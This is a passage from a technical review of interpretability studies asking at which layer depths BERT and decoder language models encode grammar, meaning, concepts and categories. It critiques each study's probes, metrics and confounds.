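The older view that a network handles grammar in its lower layers and meaning in its higher ones rests largely on two studies of BERT. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) trained probes for eight tasks on the 24-layer BERT-large. Each probe received the vectors for one or two marked parts of a sentence and predicted a label, such as a word's part of speech or whether two phrases refer to the same person.

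To assign each task a depth, they let the probe read a mix of layers and added one layer at a time. If $\Delta_\ell$ is the gain in score when layer $\ell$ becomes available, the expected layer is

$$\bar{E} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{24} \ell\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{24} \Delta_\ell}$$

Parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. When a probe could read all the layers, the weights it gave them led to the same order.

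Averages like these can fall on a layer where the score doesn't change. If a score rises by 10 points at layer 2 and by another 10 at layer 22, the expected layer is 12. This matters most for the semantic tasks, because Tenney and colleagues found syntactic information concentrated in a few layers and semantic information spread across nearly the whole network. For two of the semantic tasks, the probe weighted all layers almost equally. Equal weights on the embeddings and 24 layers average to layer 12, whatever the task.

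The two measures also differ in absolute depth. Most of the gains came in layers 1 to 7, whereas the weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to easy examples that a probe can predict from shallow statistics. Individual sentences can also break the order. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place, then as an organisation (the sports team) only after identifying it as what was "smoked".

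In *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) tested each of the 12 layers of BERT-base on ten tasks. They concluded that the lower layers represent surface features, the middle layers syntax and the upper layers meaning. The table gives the accuracy for eight of the tasks.

| What the classifier had to detect | Label in the study | Layer 1 (%) | Best (%) | Best layer |
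|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | surface | 93.9 | 96.2 | 3 |
| Which words occur | surface | 24.9 | 69.8 | 4 |
| Sequence of main phrases | syntactic | 63.6 | 84.1 | 7 |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | syntactic | 50.3 | 87.0 | 9 |
| Singular or plural subject | semantic | 77.6 | 88.1 | 6 |
| Tense | semantic | 82.2 | 90.0 | 9 |
| Two clauses swapped | semantic | 53.9 | 78.7 | 9 |
| A noun or verb replaced at random | semantic | 49.9 | 65.2 | 12 |

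The surface tasks peak early, but the syntactic and semantic tasks peak in overlapping layers. Only one of the five semantic tasks peaked in the top three layers. Decoding accuracy for tense was already 82% at layer 1 and stayed between 89.5% and 90.0% from layer 5 to layer 12, so calling layer 9 its "best layer" means little. Tense and number are also a narrow kind of meaning, and many linguists would classify them as grammar.

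Jawahar and colleagues used an untrained BERT as a control, and the result supports their account of surface properties. At layer 12, a classifier predicted sentence length with 69.5% accuracy from the trained network and 90.9% from the untrained one, so training had made this surface property harder to recover.

The difficulty of the examples also affects the depth curve. In a separate test, Jawahar and colleagues used the masked verb's vector to predict whether the verb should be singular or plural. With no misleading noun between subject and verb, accuracy rose only from 91% at layer 1 to 96% at layer 8. With one noun of the opposite number in between, it rose from 40% to 76%. The same property therefore appears nearly settled at the first layer on the easier examples but seems to take eight layers on the harder ones.

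### What remains of the older picture

Later work partly supports this account. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found roughly the same order of tasks in Dutch and multilingual versions of BERT, but the pipeline was less tidy on closer inspection. Niu, Lu and Penn re-examined both 2019 studies in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022) and judged the evidence for a clean separation by layer inconclusive.

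The claim has more support within grammar. *Derivational Probing* (2025) trained probes to recover the grammatical tree of a sentence from BERT's vectors, using 50,000 simple sentences from Wikipedia. The probes could recover small units, such as the subject phrase, from lower layers than the links between the main verb and its dependents. This is evidence that BERT builds sentence structure from small pieces to large ones, but it doesn't show that meaning emerges in later layers than grammar.

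BERT was also trained on a different task from the small models that Pandey and colleagues tested. BERT fills in missing words, while the small models predict the next token from their last hidden state, so their last few layers may rearrange or discard information to make that prediction.

### One concept, several peaks

Henry measured the normalised separation of seven concepts in 35 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The concepts are credibility, certainty, causation, temporal order, sentiment, negation and moral valence. For each one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 250 pairs of contrasting texts, and Henry compared the two sets at the last token after every layer.

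Many curves have more than one peak. Henry divides each curve at the low points between its peaks and gets an average of 2.20 regions per concept in each model. In Pythia-1.4B, temporal order peaks at 17% of the depth and again at 50%. The direction from one group centre to the other usually changes between peaks. When a concept had two peaks, the cosine between their directions averaged 0.12 to 0.41, depending on the concept. The network may separate the same texts twice in different ways, though Henry can't rule out a single direction that turns gradually.

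Henry's test did not support his prediction that the early peak reflects wording and the late one meaning. He compared the directions with the embeddings of related words, such as "reliable" for credibility, and the cosines were about 0.02 at both peaks.

The figure of 2.20 depends on how large a bump must be to count as a peak. Henry's threshold is 0.5% of the curve's maximum, which gives ten regions for the seven concepts in GPT-2 XL. A threshold of 10% gives seven, one for each concept. The regions are also defined to cover every layer, so a region needn't be a place where the network processes the concept in a special way.

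### How a definition changed the order

In May 2026, Henry reported that the seven concepts reach their main regions in a similar order across models. The rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) between a model's order and the consensus order was positive in all 26 models, with a median of 0.47. In August, a corrected version withdrew the claim. A new calculation on 29 models gave a median of 0.05, with 17 positive and 12 negative values, and Henry could no longer fully reconstruct the method used to calculate the original median.

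Seven concepts form 21 pairs, so a $\tau$ of 0.05 means that 11 pairs follow the consensus order and 10 reverse it, which is about what chance would give.

The result also depends on which of a concept's regions counts as the main one. Henry's current definition chooses the region with the highest score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{prominence}}{\bar{S}} \times \left(1 + \frac{C_{\text{peak}}}{\bar{C}}\right) \times \sqrt{\frac{\text{width}}{N}}$$

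Prominence is the height of the peak above the higher of the two low points beside it, and $\bar{S}$ is the average separation over all layers. $C$ is the share of total variance that lies along a single direction, $\bar{C}$ is its average over all layers, and $N$ is the number of layers. The alternative is to choose the region with the tallest peak.

Suppose separation in a 24-layer model rises to 0.8 at layer 5, falls to 0.5 at layer 9, rises to 1.0 at layer 18 and ends at 0.95. The late peak is higher, but it is only 0.05 above the end of the curve, while the early peak is 0.3 above the dip. If $C$ is the same at both peaks, the early region's score is nearly five times the late region's. Ranking the regions by score therefore puts the concept's main region at 21% of the model's depth, while ranking them by peak height puts it at 75%.

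When Henry used the tallest peak on the same data, the median correlation went back up to 0.43, which means 15 pairs were in the consensus order and 6 were reversed. Henry still reports 0.05 as the main result because the score was already the chosen definition, which is better practice than switching to the more favourable figure. Neither definition is the correct one, because a tall peak shows where the groups are furthest apart relative to their spread, while a prominent peak shows where the separation stands out from nearby layers.

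$\tau$ can be above zero even when the models don't agree at all. The consensus is an average over all the models, and if it includes the model being compared with it, independent random depths would give a $\tau$ of about 0.1.

The depth at which a concept peaks also depends on the texts used. In a companion study, Henry repeated the measurement in four models with pairs written by 14 language models. Broad groups of concepts kept their order, but the peaks of individual concepts moved by a median of 9.4% of the model's depth, which would be between four and five of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers. Certainty, moral valence, sentiment and causation all peak between layers 23 and 25 in that model, so their order could easily change with a new set of texts.

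### The same nouns at 30% and 72% of the depth

Schiekiera and colleagues compared hidden states with each model's own judgements of which nouns are related, using four versions of the text around each noun. In three versions, they used a fixed prompt that focused on the noun, such as a question about its meaning. In the fourth, they averaged the noun's vectors from 50 ordinary sentences.

The fixed prompts matched the model's judgements best at about 30% of the depth, and the averaged sentences at about 72%, or roughly layers 10 and 23 in a 32-layer model. The fixed prompts also gave a closer match in the early and middle layers, with a correlation of 0.47 compared with 0.31 for the averaged sentences.

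Schiekiera and colleagues suggest that averaging over natural sentences mixes a word's different senses and topics. A fixed prompt puts the same text before every noun, so its contribution is similar for all of them. The researchers also subtract each layer's average vector before comparing the nouns, which removes what the vectors have in common. Natural sentences contribute something different each time, and averaging 50 of them reduces unrelated variation only about sevenfold. The 30% peak may therefore show where information about the word itself is clearest, and the 72% peak where that information is best preserved when the context changes.

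This makes the late peaks reported by Pandey and colleagues more surprising. Their category prompts were single words, which resemble the fixed prompts because they have no varying context, yet the convergence index peaked between 75% and 86% of the depth. Their models are smaller and their measure is different. Running the three fixed prompts on GPT-2 Small with the same 30 words would show how much of the gap comes from the prompts.

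Preprocessing can change the results just as much. In *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models* (ICML 2026), Bouwens probed four instruction-tuned models for 16 task categories. Some categories, such as spatial navigation and logical reasoning, became decodable earlier than others. By default, Bouwens standardised the hidden states before training the probes. The resulting order of categories had a rank correlation of only 0.287 with the order from the raw hidden states, and 0.101 with the order after scaling each vector to length 1.

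Pandey and colleagues also scale vectors to length 1 before computing their index. Bouwens used 215 prompts, about 13 per category, and could reliably detect only strong agreement between models, a correlation of about 0.65 or more. Bouwens therefore limits the conclusions to early, middle and late phases, the most detail such a small dataset can support.

### The most useful layers are near the middle

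Another way to choose a layer is to test which one works best as input to another program. Skean and colleagues tested layers of Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba on tasks such as classifying texts, clustering them and ranking search results. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle.

The first part of this result is weaker than it sounds, since it compares the best of many layers with a single one. If all 25 sets of vectors in a 24-layer model were equally good and their scores differed only by independent noise, the last set would score highest in only 4% of tasks. Real layers resemble their neighbours, which reduces the advantage of choosing the best of many. A gain of 16% is too large to come from that choice alone, but a gain of 2% might not be.

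Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer becomes too specialised for the training task, while the middle layers have discarded noise but kept most of the useful information. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reviews a study of multilingual models that also found a decline in the later layers. The correlation between languages grew until about three quarters of the depth and then fell. Since three quarters is well past the middle, "intermediate" covers a wide range of depths.

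### When do tokens become words and phrases?

*Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2026) tested composition by changing the hidden states. At a chosen layer, the vectors of all the tokens in a word or phrase were merged into one, and the remaining layers processed the shorter sequence. If the model had already combined the tokens into a unit, merging them should do little harm.

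The researchers tested models from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3 8B on three tasks: naming the word that fits a definition, giving a synonym and giving a more general term. They tested each model only on questions it had answered correctly before the change. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy four models lost on the definition task when the researchers averaged the vectors within each word.

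| Model | First layers (1% depth) | 25% depth | 75% depth | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 9.2 | 4.9 | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 23.5 | 16.2 | 31.0 | 10.6 |
| Qwen-3B | 12.3 | 8.6 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Llama3-8B | 25.0 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 1.8 |

In three of the four models, merging did less harm the later it happened. The exception, Gemma-2B, was harmed most by merging at 75% depth. Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that the models keep processing tokens individually well into the middle layers, and that no single layer composes meaning. They propose that training rewards only the final prediction, so it doesn't push the network to combine tokens early.

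Part of the decline with depth would occur even if the model never combined anything. Merging earlier tokens after the last layer can't affect the prediction, which comes from the last token's vector alone. Merging them at 75% depth removes detail that only the remaining quarter of the layers could still have used.

A control with random groups of tokens helps to separate these explanations. In a version of Llama 3 3B fine-tuned for the task, accuracy was 68.9% when whole words were merged at 25% depth, compared with 39.0% when random groups were merged. At 75% depth, accuracy was 85.1% for whole words and 77.1% for random groups. Merging tokens from the same word therefore preserves more accuracy than merging random ones, even at 25% depth. The smaller gap at 75% is consistent with the idea that later layers depend less on separate tokens, however they are grouped.

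The merging rule also makes a large difference. In Llama 3 8B, keeping only the last token of each word at 75% depth lowered the score by 60 points, while averaging the tokens lowered it by 3. If the last token had represented the whole word by that depth, dropping the others should have lowered the score much less. Aljaafari and colleagues take this as a warning against using the last token as a summary, although in GPT-2 Large the same change lowered the score by only 6 points.

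### Words on one topic spread out, then draw together

In *Transformers as In-Context Samplers*, Adibi, Jafari and colleagues (September 2026) reported a pattern that seems to fit late grouping by topic. They gave models lists of animals, cities or foods and compared the words' vectors at each layer with points spread evenly over a sphere. In two Llama-type models and Cerebras-GPT, with 13 to 70 billion parameters, the vectors came closer to an even spread in the middle layers and moved away from it near the output. The pattern was weaker in small Qwen2.5 models. Adibi and colleagues describe the late stage as a return to structured representations that depend on the topic.

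Their measure can't support the part about topics. It is a squared maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two sets of points through the similarities within and between them. They scale every vector to length 1, and an even spread looks the same from every point on the sphere, so the formula reduces to

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j}\; e^{-(1 - \cos\theta_{ij})/\sigma^2} - c$$

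where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between two words in the same list, $\sigma$ sets the scale and $c$ is a constant. The measure rises whenever the words in a list point in more similar directions. They could do so because they are all animals, or only because of anisotropy.

Adibi and colleagues found the same curve with ordinary sentences from children's books, which suggests that it isn't specific to lists on one topic. To test for topics, they would need to compare the angles within a list to the angles between an animal list and a city list. The convergence index makes this kind of comparison using distances.

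The even spread in the middle also seems to contradict Skean and colleagues, who found that the tokens of a prompt are most compressed around the middle of models like Pythia. They measured compression with an entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the total squared length along the $i$-th main direction. Raising $e$ to the power $H$ gives an effective number of directions.

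The very long first vector could explain the contradiction. In the earlier example of ten tokens, it holds about 96% of the total squared length. If all ten vectors are at right angles, the effective number of directions is only 1.3, but it rises to 10 when each vector is scaled to length 1. The same layer can therefore look almost completely compressed or perfectly spread out, depending on the measure.

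Grouping by topic can also appear very early. Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, looked for clusters of exam questions from 57 subjects in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They found the clusters without using labels, then scored how well the clusters matched the subjects, from 0 for chance to 1 for a perfect match. With five worked examples before each question, the score reached 0.82 in Llama 3 8B, at layer 3 or 4 of 32. In later layers, the clusters followed the answer letter more closely, especially after fine-tuning.

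The examples came from a pool with only five questions per subject, so all the prompts on one subject would contain the same five examples and share most of their text. A classifier that counted words could sort them by subject almost perfectly. Without examples, the match stayed below 0.27. Doimo and colleagues interpret the increase as better recognition of the subject, but the surface confound of shared wording is at least as likely an explanation at layer 3.

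### Four proposed stages of inference

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, offer a framework that could reconcile some of these depths. They studied GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and propose four stages:

1. The first layers join neighbouring tokens into words and names. Attention in these layers goes mostly to the few tokens just before the current one.
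2. The layers up to about the middle build features, such as the sense of an ambiguous word.
3. From about the middle onwards, the network turns these features into candidates for the next token.
4. The last layers remove unlikely candidates and sharpen the prediction.

Two measurements help separate the second stage from the third. The first is a linear probe that predicts whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. For example, "bank" has different senses in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". The probe's accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell. This matches the mid-network peak that Scott and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small, but not the steady rise that Pandey and colleagues report.

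The second measurement, the logit lens, applies the model's output matrix to an earlier hidden state to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. These predictions remained very uncertain up to the middle layers. The sense of a word is therefore readable before the model's prediction of the next token becomes definite.

Lad and colleagues also counted "prediction neurons", units in the feed-forward blocks that raise the probability of particular tokens. These begin to appear around the midpoint of the network and are most common at roughly 85% of its depth. Pandey and colleagues' category peaks fall nearby, at 75% to 86%. "Cat" and "eagle" may lie close together at those depths because similar words are likely to follow them, rather than because the network is still identifying both as animals.

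The early match for nouns in fixed prompts fits the second stage, and so does the usefulness of middle layers, since their vectors would contain features that the model has not yet narrowed down to a prediction. The composition test fits less well, because averaging tokens at a quarter of the depth should not have lowered Gemma-2B's score by 16 points if the first layers had finished joining them into words. Credibility in GPT-2 XL also fits less well, because Henry finds its highest separation at layer 45 of 48, where the fourth stage should be removing features that no longer help the prediction.

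Lad and colleagues present the stages as a hypothesis, which is hard to contradict without exact boundaries because almost any depth can be assigned to some stage after the fact. A stricter test would fix the boundaries in advance, for instance from the uncertainty of the logit-lens predictions, and then check on new models whether word senses are easiest to read before the second boundary.

### The results side by side

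The studies differ in what they call semantic as much as in where they find it.

| Study | Models | Sense of "semantic" | Measure | Depth found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenney and colleagues | BERT-base and BERT-large | Roles, relations, coreference | Probes on mixed layers | Later than syntax on average, but spread widely |
| Jawahar and colleagues | BERT-base, 110M | Tense, number, altered sentences | Classifier at each layer | Best at layers 6 to 12 of 12 |
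| Pandey and colleagues | GPT-2 Small to 1.5B | Animals, vehicles, emotions | Convergence index | 75–86% |
| Lad and colleagues | GPT-2 Small to 6.9B | Sense of a word in context | Linear probe | Around the middle |
| Skean and colleagues | Tens of millions to billions | Usefulness for 32 text tasks | Task score | Often near the middle |
| Aljaafari and colleagues | GPT-2 Small to 8B | Tokens combined into words or phrases | Accuracy after merging | No single layer |
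| Henry | 70M to 14B | Seven abstract concepts | Normalised separation | 2.2 regions per concept |
| Schiekiera and colleagues | 7B to 14B | Relatedness of nouns | Similarity analysis | 30% or 72%, depending on context |
| Bouwens | Four models, including 7B and 8B | Type of task | Linear probes | Order depends on preprocessing |
| Doimo and colleagues | 7B to 70B | Exam subject | Clusters found without labels | About 10% in Llama 3 8B with five examples |
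| Adibi and colleagues | Up to 70B | Lists of words on one topic | Distance from an even spread | Spread out in the middle, closer together near the output |

Most rows differ in several respects, so the table can't show why one study finds meaning earlier than another. Better evidence comes from studies that varied one choice and kept the rest fixed. Henry varied the definition of the main region, and Schiekiera and colleagues varied the context.

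The same approach could test whether the late category peaks reflect similar predictions. A researcher could tabulate how much the model's next-token predictions differ between each pair of the 30 category words, then compare the hidden states at every layer with both this table and the table of categories. If the predictions fit the hidden states better than the categories do at 75% to 86% of the depth, and the categories add nothing once the predictions are accounted for, the late peak reflects the model's next-token predictions more than the words' meanings.

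## Do size, model family and training change the depth?

Researchers find semantic structure at different depths in different model families, and the depth shifts during training. The effect of size is harder to isolate because, in most comparisons, the small and large models also differ in training data, tokeniser or architecture.

### Two models of one size with opposite curves

Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B each have about a billion parameters, but when Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell idioms from ordinary sentences, accuracy followed opposite trends across the two models' layers. In Llama it peaked at 97.5% between layers 12 and 16, at the end of the network, while in Gemma it fell from 85% at the input to near chance.

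With only 40 sentences, each one changes the score by 2.5 percentage points. A rough 95% interval runs from 71% to 93% for Gemma's best score and from 87% to almost 100% for Llama's, so their true peaks may be equally high. The gap in the last layers is too large to be sampling error.

The choice of dimensions could still explain some of that gap, because the probes received only 15 per layer. The same few dimensions qualified at many layers in Llama, but the set changed from layer to layer in Gemma, so Gemma's curve may partly reflect which dimensions qualified.

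The distance between Gemma's two group centres is no better guide. It grew while accuracy fell, possibly only because the vectors got longer. It then dropped at the last step, which may be due to the final normalisation.

Gemma scores 85% at the input, where the pooled vector is only an average of token embeddings, so the score must come from the words themselves. The published examples suggest how words alone could separate idioms from ordinary sentences. The ordinary sentence "the dog is outside" has a subject and "is", while the idiom "bite the bullet" is a bare verb phrase.

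Bollepally and colleagues stress that the two models have equal capacity, but the models differ in tokeniser, training data and architecture, and Llama has fewer, wider layers. The experiment can't show which of these differences matters.

### One peak in a small Llama, two in a large one

Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, compared two models from one family, the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B and the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In the small model, classifiers read three kinds of property best at successively deeper layers:

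| Property | Example | Best layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of one object | "An apple" (is it edible?) | 2–7 | 7–25% |
| Relation between two objects | "A church and organ" (are they related?) | 8–12 | 29–43% |
| Validity of an analogy | "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken" | 10–15 | 36–54% |

One test of relations controls well for wording. Bogdan trained a classifier to predict whether a herbivore would eat a given food, then tested it on carnivores. The correct answer for each food is reversed between the two sets, so learning which foods go with "yes" would not help. Accuracy peaked at layer 10, in line with the other relations.

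The progression may reflect text length as well as abstraction, because the texts also get longer. In another of Bogdan's experiments, adding about 100 words of filler after the same short texts and reading the vector of the last filler word moved the peaks to deeper layers. Adding the filler before the texts made almost no difference to accuracy. This suggests that depth depends partly on how far information has to travel to reach the token that the researcher reads.

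In the 70B model, relations and analogies peaked twice, at layers 12–16 and layers 25–33. The double peak was clearest in what the attention and feed-forward blocks add to the residual stream. Bogdan calls it an emergent property of scaling because the 3B model never showed it. But Henry found several peaks per concept in models as small as Pythia-1.4B, so a double peak doesn't require 70 billion parameters. A double peak would also be easy to miss in the 3B model, because the dip between the peaks, at 20% to 31% of the depth, would cover only about layers 6 to 9.

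The second difference Bogdan reports is that accuracy read from the attention outputs zigzags from one layer to the next in the later half of the large model. The changes between neighbouring layers have an average autocorrelation of −0.33, so a rise tends to precede a fall. This is weak evidence of organisation, because the changes in a series of independent random numbers have an autocorrelation of −0.5. Stronger evidence is that the zigzags tended to fall on the same layers in different experiments, with an average correlation of 0.31 in the large model and 0.06 in the small one.

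### Emotions in twelve small models

*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) covers more model families, testing the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Jeong gave each model short passages portraying 21 emotions, such as fear and pride, then averaged the last-token vectors for each emotion and subtracted the mean of all 21. Jeong chose the layer where the resulting vectors had the lowest average cosine similarity.

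That layer was at about 38% of the depth in both Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, 41% in Mistral 7B and 54% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Its depth had a rank correlation of −0.48 with model size (p = 0.11). This is weak evidence for a size effect, and it is weaker still because the twelve models are six pairs. Jeong concludes that the best depth depends on the model family.

Only the Llama family appears at two sizes, however, and the two models are closely related. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B and then training the pruned model partly on the outputs of larger Llama models.

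The method of choosing the layer has a more basic problem. Once the mean is gone, the 21 vectors add up to zero. If $u_i$ is the $i$-th vector scaled to length 1, the average cosine is

$$\overline{\cos} = \frac{\left\|\sum_i u_i\right\|^2 - 21}{21 \times 20} \geq -\frac{1}{20}$$

When all 21 vectors have the same length, the scaled vectors also add up to zero, and the average cosine is exactly −1/20 however they are arranged. Three groups of seven identical emotion vectors, pointing 120° apart, would score as well as 21 vectors spread evenly in all directions. A layer can therefore score well because its vectors balance each other, even if the emotions are not most distinct there. The families differ on this measure, but they may separate emotions best at depths other than 38% and 54%.

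Jeong's comparison between models is more reliable. The similarities between emotions matched closely across the instruction-tuned models from the five families other than Gemma, with rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.92. All the models processed the same passages, so shared wording may explain part of the match.

Gemma-3-1B was the exception. In the base version, unrelated sentences had an average cosine of 0.997 at the chosen layer, and 16-bit computation produced invalid numbers from about layer 12. Bollepally and colleagues used the same base model in their idiom experiment and don't state their precision. They report an accuracy for every layer, so invalid numbers probably didn't enter their probes. Still, somebody should repeat the Gemma measurement in 32-bit precision, with all the dimensions, before treating its decline as typical of the family.

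The base and instruction-tuned versions of a model differ only in instruction tuning, so comparing them shows its effect. The chosen layer was the same in both versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, but moved from layer 9 to layer 15 in Gemma. Jeong suggests that instruction tuning reshapes only representations that are still immature, and acknowledges that the idea rests on one model.

### Do layers at the same relative depth match?

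If every family had its own order of processing, layers at the same relative depth should have little in common. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, tested this on 24 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, using 2,048 web texts. For each text $x$, they found the ten texts with the most similar last-token vectors at a layer, $N_f(x)$, and did the same at a layer of another model, $N_g(x)$. The similarity of the two layers is the average share of neighbours they have in common:

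$$M = \frac{1}{10 \times 2048} \sum_x \left|N_f(x) \cap N_g(x)\right|$$

Similarity was much higher than the value of about 0.005 expected from neighbours chosen at random, and it was highest for layers at roughly the same relative depth. Within one model, distant layers had different neighbours. These results extend the match that Csordás and colleagues found between two sizes of Qwen2.5 to models from different companies.

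Texts can be neighbours in both models without sharing a meaning. Seven of the ten nearest neighbours of a text about ice climbing were the same in layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and many of those neighbours ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. These layers are at 31% and 48% of their models' depth, so corresponding layers can be at quite different relative depths.

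Wolfram and Schein report that the pattern is statistically significant for every pair of models, but their test can't establish that *relative* depth is the right scale. The test compares layer pairs inside a diagonal band with those outside it, and the band widens when the models differ in depth. For an 80-layer and a 32-layer model, the band contains 61% of all pairs, including both pairs with the same layer number and pairs at the same relative depth. A plot of the best-matching layers supports relative depth more directly.

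The first 15 to 20 layers of different models tend to correspond one to one, whatever the models' size, but the middle layers of Llama-3.1-70B correspond to a much shorter stretch of layers in Mistral-7B.

Bogdan's two peaks in the 70B model can therefore be interpreted in two ways. If layers correspond by relative depth, the later peak (31–41%) matches the small model's peak for relations (29–43%), and the early peak is new. If early layers correspond by number, the early peak (layers 12–16) is the closer counterpart of that small-model peak (layers 8–12), and the later peak is new.

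The correspondence also depends on the input. With random strings of characters, models still agreed on which strings were neighbours, but this agreement was no longer linked to depth. The early and late layers grouped strings by their last few characters. Instruction tuning changed the late layers of Gemma-2-9B, but only when the inputs were instructions.

### A semantic grouping that fades

Training can build a semantic grouping and later weaken it. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) starts from a theory called neural collapse, which predicts that a network trained long enough on balanced labels will place all examples with the same label at a single point, with the points for different labels equally far apart. Long passages of text almost never repeat, so a language model usually gets only one correct next token for each. Under this theory, its vectors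 should end up with no trace of similarity in meaning.

Zhao's team trained small transformers on artificial languages. In the simplest language, each of 800 inputs contains an arbitrary number, a shade such as "dark red" and a shape such as "small circle". The model has to predict one of eight labels, such as "red circle". At each stage of training, the team correlated the similarities between last-layer vectors with two tables. The semantic table counts shared attributes, so a red circle and a red square score 1, and a red circle and a blue square score 0. The label table records only whether two inputs have the same label.

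Early in training, some models correlated almost perfectly with the semantic table. Later, that correlation fell while the correlation with the label table rose. The two tables overlap because inputs with the same label share both attributes, so even a fully collapsed model would have a correlation of about 0.71 with the semantic table. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only inputs with different labels, and found the same rise and fall.

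They explain the early phase with a simpler model that adds up token vectors, in which every red input contains the same "red" token. If the initial predictions are nearly uniform, the first training step moves the vector of an input with label $k$ by an amount approximately proportional to

$$\sum_j \left(\delta_{jk} + m\,s_{jk}\right) w_j$$

where $w_j$ is the output direction for label $j$, $m$ is the number of inputs per label, $s_{jk}$ is the number of attributes that labels $j$ and $k$ share, and $\delta_{jk}$ is 1 if they are the same label and 0 otherwise. With 100 inputs per label, a red circle moves towards "red circle" with weight 201, towards "red square" with weight 100 and towards "blue square" with weight 0. The grouping arises because any update to the "red" token moves all the red inputs at once.

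In this simple model, the semantic grouping comes from shared tokens. The transformers' task was harder because "dark red" and "light red" are different tokens. A near-perfect match with the semantic table means they learned to treat the shades as one category.

The change differed across layers. Grouping by label was generally strongest near the output. In the simplest language, similarity by attribute could persist in the earlier and middle layers after it had weakened in the last layers. In the two more complex languages, which have a grammar, the upper layers often showed both grouping by label and similarity by attribute. Larger models generally moved further in both phases. In the languages with a grammar, width mattered more than the number of layers.

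These models went through their data up to 10,000 times, whereas language models usually see most of their training text only once or a few times. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the late phase also occurs in language models. If it does, two models of the same size could have category peaks at different depths just because one was trained for longer.

### Semantic roles in four sizes

In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained four models of different sizes with the same tokeniser on the same text, about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia. They tested whether the models could identify who did what to whom. For "The dog took a long walk in the park", one question is "Who took a walk?" The score measures the overlap between the predicted and correct answers. Parameter counts exclude embeddings.

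| Transformer layers | 0.4M | 3.2M | 18.9M | 56.7M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, frozen | 24.2 | 25.3 | 25.5 | 26.1 |
| Pretrained, frozen | 36.4 | 39.6 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| Pretrained, then fine-tuned | 44.6 | 53.3 | 63.8 | 65.8 |

Pretraining added 12 points in the smallest model and 19 in the largest. However, only the layers and position vectors were frozen, so the token embeddings could still adapt to the task. In a stricter test, where only the embedding of a separator token and the final output step could change, pretraining gave a statistically significant benefit only in the two larger models. This weakens the claim that role information emerges even at the smallest scale.

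Neurons that respond selectively to agents, places or manner were concentrated in the first two layers, but the vectors for different roles separated more in deeper layers. Fine-tuning changed the deeper layers most, which is consistent with the effect of instruction tuning on Gemma-2-9B.

The function of individual neurons also changed with size. Setting the agent neurons to zero before fine-tuning lowered the score for agents in the two smaller models and raised it in the two larger ones. Each result comes from a single run, but Griffiths and Musolesi found the same trend with size in GPT-2 and Pythia over five runs. Such neurons found in a tiny model may therefore not have the same function in a bigger one.

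### Three phases of pretraining

Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), followed OLMo-2 and Pythia through training using public checkpoints. They calculated an effective number of directions from an entropy, much as Skean and colleagues did, but used the last-token vectors of 15,000 web texts instead of the tokens of one prompt. This number fell sharply at first, then grew two- to threefold, then shrank again as the variance concentrated in fewer directions. The same phases appeared in intermediate layers and in models below 1 billion parameters.

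During the expansion, Pythia's predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short word sequences in its training text. Most of the improvement on factual questions came during the later compression. Neither phase is necessarily a change in semantic structure, because the measure used to identify them doesn't use categories. An expansion could still lower the convergence index by adding differences between texts that are unrelated to categories such as animals or vehicles, even if those categories stayed intact.

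### Which comparisons isolate size?

Few of these studies change size alone, and the earlier comparison of matched texts in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 9B doesn't either.

| Comparison | Does size change? | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B (Bollepally and colleagues) | hardly | Data, tokeniser, architecture |
| Llama 3B and 70B (Bogdan) | yes | Model version, instruction tuning, pruning |
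| Six small models (Jeong) | yes | Data, tokeniser, architecture |
| 24 models (Wolfram and Schein) | yes | Data, tokeniser and architecture in most pairs |
| Artificial languages (Zhao and colleagues) | yes | Nothing |
| Four Wikipedia models (Griffiths and Musolesi) | yes | Nothing, though the largest is less fully trained |
| Pythia models (Li and colleagues) | yes | Nothing, with the data in the same order |

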